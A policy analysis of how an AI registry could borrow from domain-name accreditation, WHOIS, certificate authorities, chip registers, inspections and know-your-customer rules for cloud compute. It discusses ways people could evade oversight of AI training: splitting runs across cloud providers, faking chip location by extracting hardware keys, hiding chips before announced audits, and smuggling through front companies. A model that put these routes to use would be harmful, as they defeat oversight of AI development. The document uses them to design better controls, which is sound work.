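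If an agent does register, its name can be useful evidence of who is behind it. An ANS certificate ties the agent to whoever controls a domain. Under the proposed rules, a .agent name would go further and tie it to someone who had accepted responsibility. If a registered agent booked the wrong flight or leaked a customer's data, the customer would know there was someone to complain to, and a court might be able to find out who. Legal liability would still need to be settled separately. Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly authorized it to act.

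The name provides much less information about the agent itself. MuleSoft uses ANS registration to show whether an agent is "trusted and verified", but the check covers domain ownership, and the result stands even if the operator later replaces the model. The Agent Community itself says that a domain name does not make an agent safe.

A voluntary registry also can't show how many agents are missing. A registry that lists 10,000 agents would look the same whether 12,000 or 12 million were in use. To estimate the total, a regulator would need information from companies that unlisted agents can't easily avoid, such as those that supply their computing power.

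## Accreditation of intermediaries and the accuracy of their records

Registrars check the people who buy domain names so that ICANN doesn't have to. The third premise, delegated checking, is that an AI registry could rely on intermediaries in the same way. Registrars have handled far more customers than ICANN could have managed alone, but they have been much better at collecting contact details than at verifying them.

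### What accreditation requires

ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* defines accreditation as setting minimum standards for registering names, recognising the companies that meet them and signing a contract with each one. Accreditation differs from a licence because selling domain names without it is not a crime. But ICANN ordinarily requires the registries for .com, .org and other generic domains to use accredited registrars, so an unaccredited company can sell those names only as a reseller for another company.

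Applicants for registrar accreditation must show financial stability, technical capability and business expertise, according to *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study for ICANN of where criminals buy domain names. Under the accreditation agreement, a registrar must also carry at least $500,000 of liability insurance and pay a yearly fee of up to $4,000, plus variable fees. Its main contact takes a free online course, and an executive certifies every year that the company is complying. ICANN may audit the registrar up to twice a year and visit its offices on ten days' notice. These conditions test whether a company can run a registrar properly, but not how well it can spot fraudsters.

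The registrar must collect contact details for the registrant and for the people who handle technical and administrative matters. Registrants promise to give accurate details and to correct them within seven days of a change. If they deliberately give false details, or ignore the registrar's questions about the details for more than 15 days, the registrar has grounds to suspend or cancel the domain name.

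Registrars have 15 days to verify a new customer's contact details. In practice, they confirm that an email address or telephone number works and that the other details are in the right format. A fraudster with a new email account and a stranger's postal address can pass this check, and can use the domain name while the registrar is still waiting for a reply. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), a briefing for the committee of governments that advises ICANN, lists re-examining the 15-day limit as one of the governments' aims.

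The registrar also deposits a copy of its customer records with ICANN or an outside firm called an escrow agent. The agent may check only that the deposit is complete, consistent and in the proper format. If the registrar fails, ICANN can use the copy to move the customers to another registrar, but the new registrar also receives any false details in the records.

A registrar that breaks the agreement can lose its accreditation in four steps:

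1. ICANN sends the registrar a notice of breach and publishes it.
2. The registrar has 21 days to put things right.
3. If it fails, ICANN can give 15 days' notice of termination.
4. The registrar can start arbitration during those 15 days. Otherwise the termination takes effect.

ICANN can also terminate a registrar for three fundamental breaches within 12 months, or stop it from registering new names for up to a year. ICANN's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) gives the timeline for one registrar, Netestate. ICANN sent the breach notice on 11 February, with a deadline of 4 March. It announced the termination on 1 April, effective on 17 April, 65 days after the breach notice.

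### The 2024 rules on abusive domains

Until 2024, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse and "respond appropriately", but the agreement didn't clearly require them to stop the abuse. The trade news site Domain Incite quotes the paragraph that changed this. A registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a name for DNS abuse must now promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. DNS abuse means phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or bank details), malware, botnets, pharming (redirecting people to fake websites), and spam that delivers any of these.

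ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024) explains why the new rules set no deadlines. If a criminal breaks into a bakery's website and adds a phishing page, suspending the domain also takes the bakery offline. If the criminal bought the domain for phishing, suspending it harms no honest party. The negotiators feared a fixed rule would lead to excessive action in the first case and delay in the second. The drawback is that ICANN has to argue about what "promptly" means in each case.

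Registrars and registries proposed the amendments themselves, on the understanding that they would not cover website content. The registrars' amendment needed approval from registrars managing 90% of names, after an adjustment that limited the weight of the largest. Not voting counted as a no. The amendment passed, but the threshold gives large registrars considerable power to block changes to their own contract. ICANN can also bind registrars through its separate policy process.

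ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations under the new rules in their first two years and resolved more than 480, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a registrar's summary of figures ICANN released in June 2026. The investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive names. Nosyk and colleagues cite a count of 725,000 names that criminals registered and that appeared on blocklists in a single year, 2022–23. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of abuse, and registrars also remove many names without prompting from ICANN. Even so, ICANN's investigations clearly reach only a small part of the problem.

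ICANN depends heavily on complaints, most of which it can't use. The monthly figures on ICANN's dashboard (2026) add up to 14,018 abuse complaints closed from July 2025 to June 2026. ICANN closed 97% of them as invalid, leaving 475. A surge in May 2026 raised the share, but without that month it would still be about 95%. ICANN checks whether a complaint falls within its contracts, not whether the reported phishing took place, so a domain named in an invalid complaint may still be harmful. *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026) records 4,420 new abuse complaints in April 2026, more than four times the average for the previous year.

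Formal penalties for abuse have been rare. By 5 December 2025, ICANN had opened 463 investigations under the amendments and issued four breach notices, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). It issued another in January 2026 under a different part of the agreement, over a registrar's failure to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains. Failure to pay fees is much easier to prove than slow investigation, and Hedlund lists eleven registrars that received termination notices in April 2026 alone, mainly for nonpayment.

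### The first registrar to lose its accreditation over abuse

ICANN first terminated a registrar for DNS abuse in August 2026. *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), by NetBeacon, an institute that the .org registry set up, describes the case. The registrar, Trustname, advertised itself as "bulletproof" and promised to give its customers the benefit of the doubt. Some of its domains impersonated banks and a government tax agency. It received four breach notices within 78 days.

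The third notice, ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), shows how a registrar can appear to comply. Trustname had all the evidence about one domain by 2 July but took until 11 July to confirm that the site was stealing payment card details. It blamed the delay on reviewing the oldest reports first, although it had told ICANN in June that it was giving phishing priority. Trustname also told ICANN that it had suspended the name, but the name was still active on 13 July. It said it had removed the suspension by accident and had since restored it, but ICANN found the name active again on 14 July.

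CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that ICANN also terminated the registrar IPIP, over failures involving its public lookup service, escrow deposits, fees and access to hidden registration data. NetBeacon sees the Trustname case as proof that the amendments "have teeth". The case shows that ICANN will use its strongest sanction, but Trustname kept its accreditation for 93 days after the first notice. Its customers also keep their domain names, which ICANN transfers to another registrar at no extra cost. This protects honest customers, along with any fraudsters nobody has reported.

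ICANN is trying to rely less on complaints. Since July 2025 it has been auditing the registrars with the highest concentration of reported abuse. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) sets out a plan to look for violations that neither complaints nor audits reveal. Another proposal would require a registrar to investigate a customer's other domains after a report about one of them. It was still at an early stage in June, according to webhosting.today (2026). The present rules don't require this, so a fraudster who loses one of 200 domains can keep using the rest until someone reports them.

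### Where criminals buy their names

Malicious registrations cluster at a few registrars. To find out why, Nosyk and colleagues collected 534,000 web addresses that appeared on three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. These belonged to 108,000 domains, many of them legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. The researchers kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when they appeared on a list and that a registrar or registry removed from the DNS within the next month. This left 28,000 domains at 157 registrars. The top 20 registrars accounted for 83.8% of these domains.

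The researchers then compared combinations of registrar and top-level domain on 73 features, including price, payment methods and identity checks. They used a statistical model to estimate how the number of malicious names changes with each feature when the others stay the same.

| Feature | Change in malicious registrations |
|---|---:|
| Price lower by $1 | +49% |
| Free extras such as web hosting | +88% |
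| Software access for opening accounts or registering names in bulk | +401% |
| Strict conditions on who can register | −63% |

If the price effect compounds, as it usually does in models of this kind, a $3 discount would more than triple the number of malicious names. Because discounts also attract honest customers, the researchers compared malicious and benign registrations. CADE's *ICANN's new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration* reports that this sample contained over 29,000 domains, half malicious and half benign. Discounts attracted criminals more than honest buyers. Restrictions made a registration about 19% less likely to be malicious.

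These are associations, and a registrar that sells cheap names in bulk may also be lax in ways the study didn't measure. A more serious limitation is that the study counted a name only if someone took it down within a month, so a registrar that ignored reports would appear to have less abuse than it did. The study also found that the speed of removal made little difference to abuse. The researchers suggest this is because even a short attack can benefit the attacker, but their data excluded the slowest removals.

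A 2024 report by the firm Interisle also found that attackers exploited cheap, unrestricted registration, especially in bulk, according to M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse and co-sponsored the report. Newer estimates of total abuse are more contentious. CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure* suggests that criminals may control a striking share of new generic names. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* objects that Interisle's latest count uses broad blocklists, which can include names with a bad reputation even when there isn't the evidence a registrar would need to suspend them.

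Stricter checks in one place may just move the abuse elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues recall that spammers switched to other top-level domains after China's .cn registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10.

### Who pays for the checking

A registrar earns its money from the customers it is supposed to check, not from the victims of phishing, and a fraudster pays as much as anyone else. *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026) reported in January that more than half the names at MainReg, a fast-growing Bulgarian registrar, appeared to be abusive. A registrar in that position would lose much of its business if it enforced the rules.

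Even a registrar with few criminal customers has a reason to check buyers' identities only lightly. Suppose a hypothetical registrar sells 100,000 names a year, keeps $2 on each, and sells 2% of them to fraudsters. Turning the fraudsters away would cost it only $4,000. But if an identity check costs $1.50, checking every buyer would cost $150,000, three quarters of its earnings. It would also lose honest customers who didn't want to wait.

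Checking only suspicious registrations is much cheaper than checking all of them. The registries for .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to flag suspicious names at registration. If the hypothetical registrar checked only the most suspicious 5% of its sales, it would spend $7,500. Large registrars also have reputations to protect, and several, including GoDaddy and Tucows, agreed on a voluntary framework against abuse in 2019. The incentive problem is therefore worst among small registrars that compete on price. A common minimum standard helps because registrars that do the checks don't lose customers to registrars that skip them. ICANN has a milder conflict of interest, since its income also grows with the number of registrations.

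### The rise and fall of the public ownership record

For decades anyone could look up who held a domain name through WHOIS, which began in the early 1980s as a directory of ARPANET users. ICANN's agreement with registrars required them to publish each registrant's name and postal address, and full details of the technical and administrative contacts. Police, trademark lawyers and journalists relied on these records. Spammers used them too, and many registrants paid for privacy services that replaced their details with a company's.

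Estimates of WHOIS accuracy depend on the test used. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office looked for obviously false details, such as a telephone number of all nines, and estimated that about 5% of .com, .net and .org names had them. It reported 45 of the errors it found, and a month later registrants had corrected only 11. In 2010 NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, applied a much stricter test in a study for ICANN. It tried to confirm that the registrant's address was real, that the named person was associated with it, and that this person acknowledged holding the domain. Only about 23% of some 1,400 records passed all three checks.

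ICANN later tested regularly whether the contact details worked. In 2018, about nine in ten email addresses worked, but only about six in ten telephone numbers did. ICANN had planned a further phase to check registrants' identities, but never carried it out.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and exposed registrars to large fines for publishing the names and home addresses of private individuals. ICANN responded with temporary rules that let registrars hide most personal details. Although the regulation protects only people, many registrars also hid the details of companies because they couldn't easily tell the two apart. ICANN also suspended its accuracy tests, so outsiders lost the regular measurements of the records' quality as well as access to the records themselves.

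A newer system, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), replaced WHOIS for generic domains in January 2025. It returns information in a standard format that software can read, and it can show different details to different users. A police officer could in principle see a name and address that an ordinary visitor couldn't, but people still have to decide who should have that access.

ICANN tried to organise requests for hidden details through the Registration Data Request Service, a pilot that ran from November 2023 to November 2025 (ICANN, 2026). The service forwarded requests to registrars, which took part voluntarily and decided whether to disclose the details. After six months, 88 registrars had joined, covering 57% of generic domains (ICANN, 2024).

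ICANN's *Registration Data Request Service Usage Metrics* (2024) counts 859 closed requests in the service's first few months. Registrars denied 597 of them, approved 174 (20%) and partly approved 11. In the other 77 cases, the information was already public. Registrars cited the law in more than a third of the denials. Many of the other denied requests were incomplete or broke the service's terms. The rate of full or partial approval rises to about 32% when these requests are excluded, along with the few sent to the wrong registrar and those for public information.

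Tucows left the pilot partly because of these statistics, according to Domain Incite's *Tucows quits ICANN's Whois disclosure pilot*. OpenSRS, Tucows's wholesale business, explains in *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)* that many users of the pilot service were registrants looking for help, and that it had to record their misdirected requests as denials. That would make the official success rate too low. Even so, ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025) calls the service "marginally helpful" but not a proven success.

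ICANN now enforces a duty to handle requests for hidden registration details, but it receives few complaints about them. Between September 2025 and March 2026 it received 77 complaints and opened 26 investigations, according to ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post-Registration Data Policy* (2026).

European law has since moved back towards accuracy and access. Article 28 of NIS2, a cybersecurity directive from 2022, requires member states to make registries and registrars keep accurate and complete registration data. These companies must adopt and publish procedures for verifying the data, publish any details that aren't personal, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. But the directive leaves much of the detail to national law, and most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing the necessary legislation. The directive also doesn't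 set a single method of verification, so a registrar may still be able to comply in some countries by confirming that an email address works.

### Why browsers have more power over certificate authorities

Certificate authorities have the same incentive problem as registrars, because website operators choose, and often pay, the authority that signs their certificates. But certificate authorities face much more effective discipline than registrars, because browser makers decide which authorities their software trusts.

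In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists within days of the discovery, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Browser makers take longer to act on failures that build up gradually. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established authority, starting that November, after a series of compliance failures. Entrust then sold its public certificate business.

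This sanction is powerful because browsers check certificates automatically. Visitors to a website with a rejected certificate see a full-page warning, and most leave. The website's operator will therefore switch quickly to another authority, which is easy because many compete and some issue certificates for free. Browser makers can also limit the damage by rejecting only certificates issued after a certain date, as Google did with Entrust. A handful of companies control nearly all browsers, so a distrusted authority can't find enough users elsewhere.

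Browser makers also don't depend on certificate authorities for their income, but they are not wholly disinterested. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors.

ICANN has nothing comparable. Browsers don't warn visitors that a website bought its name from Trustname, and visitors can't insist that a registrar checked the owner properly. For an AI registry, it would matter a great deal whether the companies that use the record could refuse entries from a careless checker and had a reason to.

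### Who could check AI systems

Model hosts are companies that store models or run them for others. Hugging Face lets people share public models for free and earns money from subscriptions and computing services, while cloud companies charge customers to use the models they host. A host that has the weights can confirm that a file is the one listed in the registry by checking its hash, but it can't tell from the file who trained the model or whether the uploader described the training honestly. It also can't see what people do with an open-weight model after they download it. Hosts earn more when they offer more models, so they have little reason to turn doubtful ones away.

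Resellers of model access buy it from developers or hosts and charge their own customers for it. They can check a customer's payment details and perhaps identity, much as cloud providers can, but they cannot easily confirm which model is answering. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the published weights, and found that 11 of the services gave measurably different answers. A provider might have compressed the model or changed its settings, with or without telling anyone.

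The results on malicious domain names also raise concerns about resellers. Cheap accounts that software can open and use automatically seem to attract criminals, and access to models is normally sold through such accounts. ICANN's rules for domain resellers offer a useful precedent. A registrar is accountable for its resellers, and the resellers must name the registrar when a customer asks. Similarly, a developer could be accountable for its resellers, and each reseller could be required to disclose where its model came from.

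Outside evaluators could check the most important facts, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or whether its safeguards work, but they are also the most exposed to the developer's influence. If the developer pays, an evaluator that gives a harsh verdict may not get the next contract. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's cooperation unless it has a legal right of access to the model. Both kinds of evaluator can test only the version they receive. Before the result could be applied to a public service, someone would have to confirm that the service runs the same weights with the same safeguards.

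The registry could reduce evaluators' incentive to favor the developers who pay them by collecting a fee from every developer, as New York's law allows its AI office to do, and assigning the evaluators itself. But it would be hard to find enough qualified evaluators who don't also want consulting work from the same few companies. Accreditation rules could require evaluators to disclose such work, and a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests. These checks would be affordable for a few dozen frontier models, although nobody could examine hundreds of millions of domain names so closely.

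### Trade secrets and public access

The main reason for hiding domain records was to protect individuals' privacy. Frontier developers are companies, so a public register of their names and models would raise few privacy problems. They would object that publishing details of training methods, security or test results could help competitors and attackers. This objection is partly reasonable, because it would be dangerous to publish a report on how to get around a model's safeguards before the developer had fixed them.

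An AI evaluator's mistakes would also be much harder to find if only the developer and the registry could read its reports. Since certificate authorities began to record certificates in public logs, outsiders have found mistakes that the authorities and their auditors missed. In 2015, for example, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for Google's domain without permission.

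ICANN's treatment of registrars suggests a workable way to divide public from confidential information. ICANN is not allowed to release audit material that a registrar has marked as a trade secret unless the law requires it. But it publishes its breach notices with dates and reasons, so outsiders know that Trustname twice reported a suspension that was not in force. An AI registry could likewise publish each model's name, developer and evaluator, the kinds of test, the overall result and any breach notices, while keeping the weights and dangerous test details confidential.

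Researchers and officials would sometimes need the confidential part. The domain request service gives little reason to expect that developers would disclose much if they could decide whether to answer. A deadline like the 72 hours in NIS2 would at least guarantee an answer. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide what counts as a trade secret, since a company could otherwise use the label to hide an embarrassing test result.

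## Chips and data centres as the thing to register

Chips cannot be copied the way a model's weights can. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with heavy power connections. A register of chips would therefore avoid most of the difficulty of deciding what an entry refers to. But it would not show how the chips are used, since the same chip can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or simulate the climate.

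### How a chip differs from an address block

| | Address block | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry names | A range of numbers | A device with its own serial number |
| Supply | Fixed, for IPv4 | Limited by factory capacity, but growing |
| Who hands it out | IANA and five regional registries | A few manufacturers |
| Usual quantity | Blocks of 256 or more | Thousands at a time, to data centre operators |
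| Use without an entry | Other networks may refuse the traffic | Works normally |
| Unrecorded move | Visible in other networks' routing tables | Often invisible from outside |

Individual chips are easier to identify than models. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory that would link each number to the chip's owner.

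AI chips and IPv4 addresses are both scarce, but the supply of IPv4 addresses is fixed, while manufacturers make better chips every year. Any chips that a register missed at the start would therefore matter less as they aged. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. Many of those chips also lack the security features that inspectors would need.

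Chip owners would depend less on a register, because a chip is physical property and runs just as well if its owner isn't registered. A chip register would have to be compulsory, but it would have a big advantage over vehicle registration because very few factories make the product. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the class that efficient training requires. If the manufacturers sold only to registered buyers, a company would depend on the register until its chips arrived.

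That dependence ends after delivery unless the manufacturer builds it into the chip. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, set a precedent when it used firmware (software built into a device) to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

### A register with inspections

Shavit takes nuclear inspections as the main precedent. The plan works as follows:

1. A group of governments monitors the factories and counts the chips. If any disappear on the way to a buyer, the last recorded holder is responsible.
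2. The directory links each chip to its final owner, who reports resales and losses.
3. At random moments, the chip's firmware records a hash of whatever part of a model is in its memory.
4. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings.
5. Inspectors choose chips at random. They confirm that the owner still has them, look for tampering and compare the hashes with the training records.

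The scheme is still a proposal, but governments could probably keep the directory and check serial numbers with familiar methods. Verifying what the chips have been used for is much harder. When Shavit wrote, nobody had a provably secure way to tell a genuine training record from a forged one, and researchers had already fooled an early method. The inspectors would also have to exempt some chips, because they couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

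### How many chips it takes to train a model and to run it

The number of chips in a training run depends on how fast they work and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second × seconds)

The New York and California laws apply to runs at a threshold of 10^26 operations. A run of that size needs about 29,000 chips if each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts. A developer could use only 1,000 chips to avoid notice, but the run would then take almost eight years.

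Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The chips mainly need enough memory to hold the weights, so the minimum number is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. The table covers two kinds of chip, one with 80 gigabytes of memory, which was common in 2023, and one with 288 gigabytes, the same as Nvidia's B300.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
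|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 billion | 16 | 200 GB | 3 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 4 | 50 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 7 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |

A single server with eight B300 chips could hold a copy of the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, even with some additional memory needed for conversations in progress. The training run needs as many chips as 3,600 such servers contain.

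This difference largely determines what random inspections can find. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips in the world, the number Shavit uses for projections. Inspectors who pick chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 29,000 after inspecting about 800 chips. For the same chance of finding at least one of the eight chips in a single server, they would need to inspect about 2.5 million.

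Shavit's own estimate is for smaller runs of 10^25 operations on faster chips. Detecting one anywhere on earth within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would grow in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

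A chip register can therefore reveal large training runs and any service that needs thousands of chips to answer millions of people, but not small deployments, such as a copied model on a consumer graphics card. Enforcing rules on small deployments would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

### What the smuggling cases reveal

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling cases offer some evidence of how well anyone can keep track of chips. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of the charges, and the cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found.

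*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common route. A front company buys the chips legally from an American supplier, the paperwork lists a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. One front company was Janford Realtor, a Florida business. Two of the eleven defendants have pleaded guilty. A register that recorded only the first sale would have listed the front companies as the owners.

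The Department of Justice has charged the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

Inspections can fail too. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro Computer servers. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* lists relabelling goods among the alleged methods. An inspector would have to read the serial number from the chip itself, because a label on the box is weak evidence of what is inside.

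A register would also depend on honest reports from the companies that make and sell the hardware. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

At the usual eight chips each, those 130 servers contain 1,040 chips. Even if each chip delivered 10^15 useful operations a second, they would need about three years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But they could hold 130 copies of a trillion-parameter model. In the much larger Super Micro case, $2.5 billion would buy more than 60,000 chips if a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. That is twice as many as the training run in the example needs, but the chips may have gone to many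 different customers.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would make it harder to move a chip without anyone noticing. In one version, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

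maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so this is a real risk. An owner could also unplug the chip, but a missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

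The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster says they never put this in writing.

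The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism, which could be location checks or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move smuggled chips out before the auditors arrived. This is a good objection, because the sampling calculations above work only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

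Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their chances improved in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies she is a spy, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering legislation on 3 December.

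### When the registered owner is not the user

Address leasing shows a problem that a registry of chips and data centres could also face. When a holder leases out a block of addresses, as the company Cloud Innovation does with addresses it received from AFRINIC, the registry may still list only the holder even though someone else runs the network. An investigator who looks up the source of an attack then finds the holder, who may know little about the lessee.

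Companies also commonly rent computing power. A chip can stay in its registered building in Malaysia and pass every location check while a company in Beijing trains a model on it. The Korea Times reports that in November, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared tighter rules. There may also be several intermediaries between the owner and the user. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

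Rented computing is easier to supervise than leased addresses in one respect. A cloud company runs the machines, bills by the hour and can cut off a customer at any time, while a company that leases out addresses need not carry the tenant's traffic. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose using this control by having American cloud companies check their largest customers, much as banks check their customers.

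The cloud company would convert each customer's chip-hours into a total number of operations. Before that total crossed a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, the company would check the customer's incorporation papers, directors and beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least 25% of it). The company would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. It would report high-risk customers to the government.

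These checks would make shell companies harder to use. A firm like Janford Realtor would have to name the people behind it and explain why a property business needed a supercomputer. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, but any partner who controlled the company would still count.

A customer might also split the work, as some American bank customers have split cash transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file on those above $10,000. An AI developer could train a model for ten days at one cloud company, then move the half-trained weights to another and continue. Across ten companies, each would supply only a tenth of the total. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to catch this, but American competition law may restrict such sharing. Another solution would be to count the chips a customer rents at once, because this developer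 would still need 29,000 every day. Shavit would also make developers start each run from random values that an inspector can verify, so that nobody could pass off a continued run as a new one.

A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer uses, so the scheme would need no access to the customer's code or data, which would limit the intrusion on privacy. But the company can't easily confirm what the customer is doing, because training a model and running one for many users both take a lot of computing power, and some cloud services are designed so that the provider can't see the customer's data. The way a customer asks for its chips to be connected may help show how it is using them.

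Banking also shows how expensive compliance can be. One estimate puts global spending on financial crime compliance at $274.1 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a far smaller burden because only a handful of customers would reach the threshold. Enforcement may matter more than cost. Regulators did little to enforce American bank reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

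### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026, the United States applied export controls to rented computing rather than imposing a general duty to check customers. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

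Morrison Foerster, a law firm, summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

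Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, they could run 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. The rule therefore covers medium-sized deployments as well as training, but only for customers from the listed countries.

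Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites. The ultimate-parent test should also cover the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. It may not cover a shell company owned directly by an individual, which is a reason to check beneficial owners as well.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department more tools to stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad.

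### Distributed training and chips outside the scheme

A developer might avoid large data centres by training a model across many small ones. This is already possible on a modest scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the European Commission's approximation, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the run in the example. Larger distributed runs would make customer checks less effective, because each cloud company might see nothing unusual. A directory of owners would be less affected. If 100 sites each contributed 290 chips, the total would still be 29,000, and random inspections would be just as likely to find one of them, provided that inspectors sampled from all the world's chips rather than one owner at a time.

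Better training methods are a more lasting problem. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, they need a tenth of the chips, and inspectors must check about ten times as many chips to detect the training. A register could still cover frontier models but miss models as capable as those at the frontier a few years earlier.

Countries can also make their own chips, as China does. Shavit thinks other governments could detect a new factory by monitoring sales of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. But inspectors wouldn't gain the right to enter a factory just because it had been detected. Unlike an address registry, a chip register would offer Chinese companies no technical benefit, and they would have good reason to see it as an extension of American export controls.

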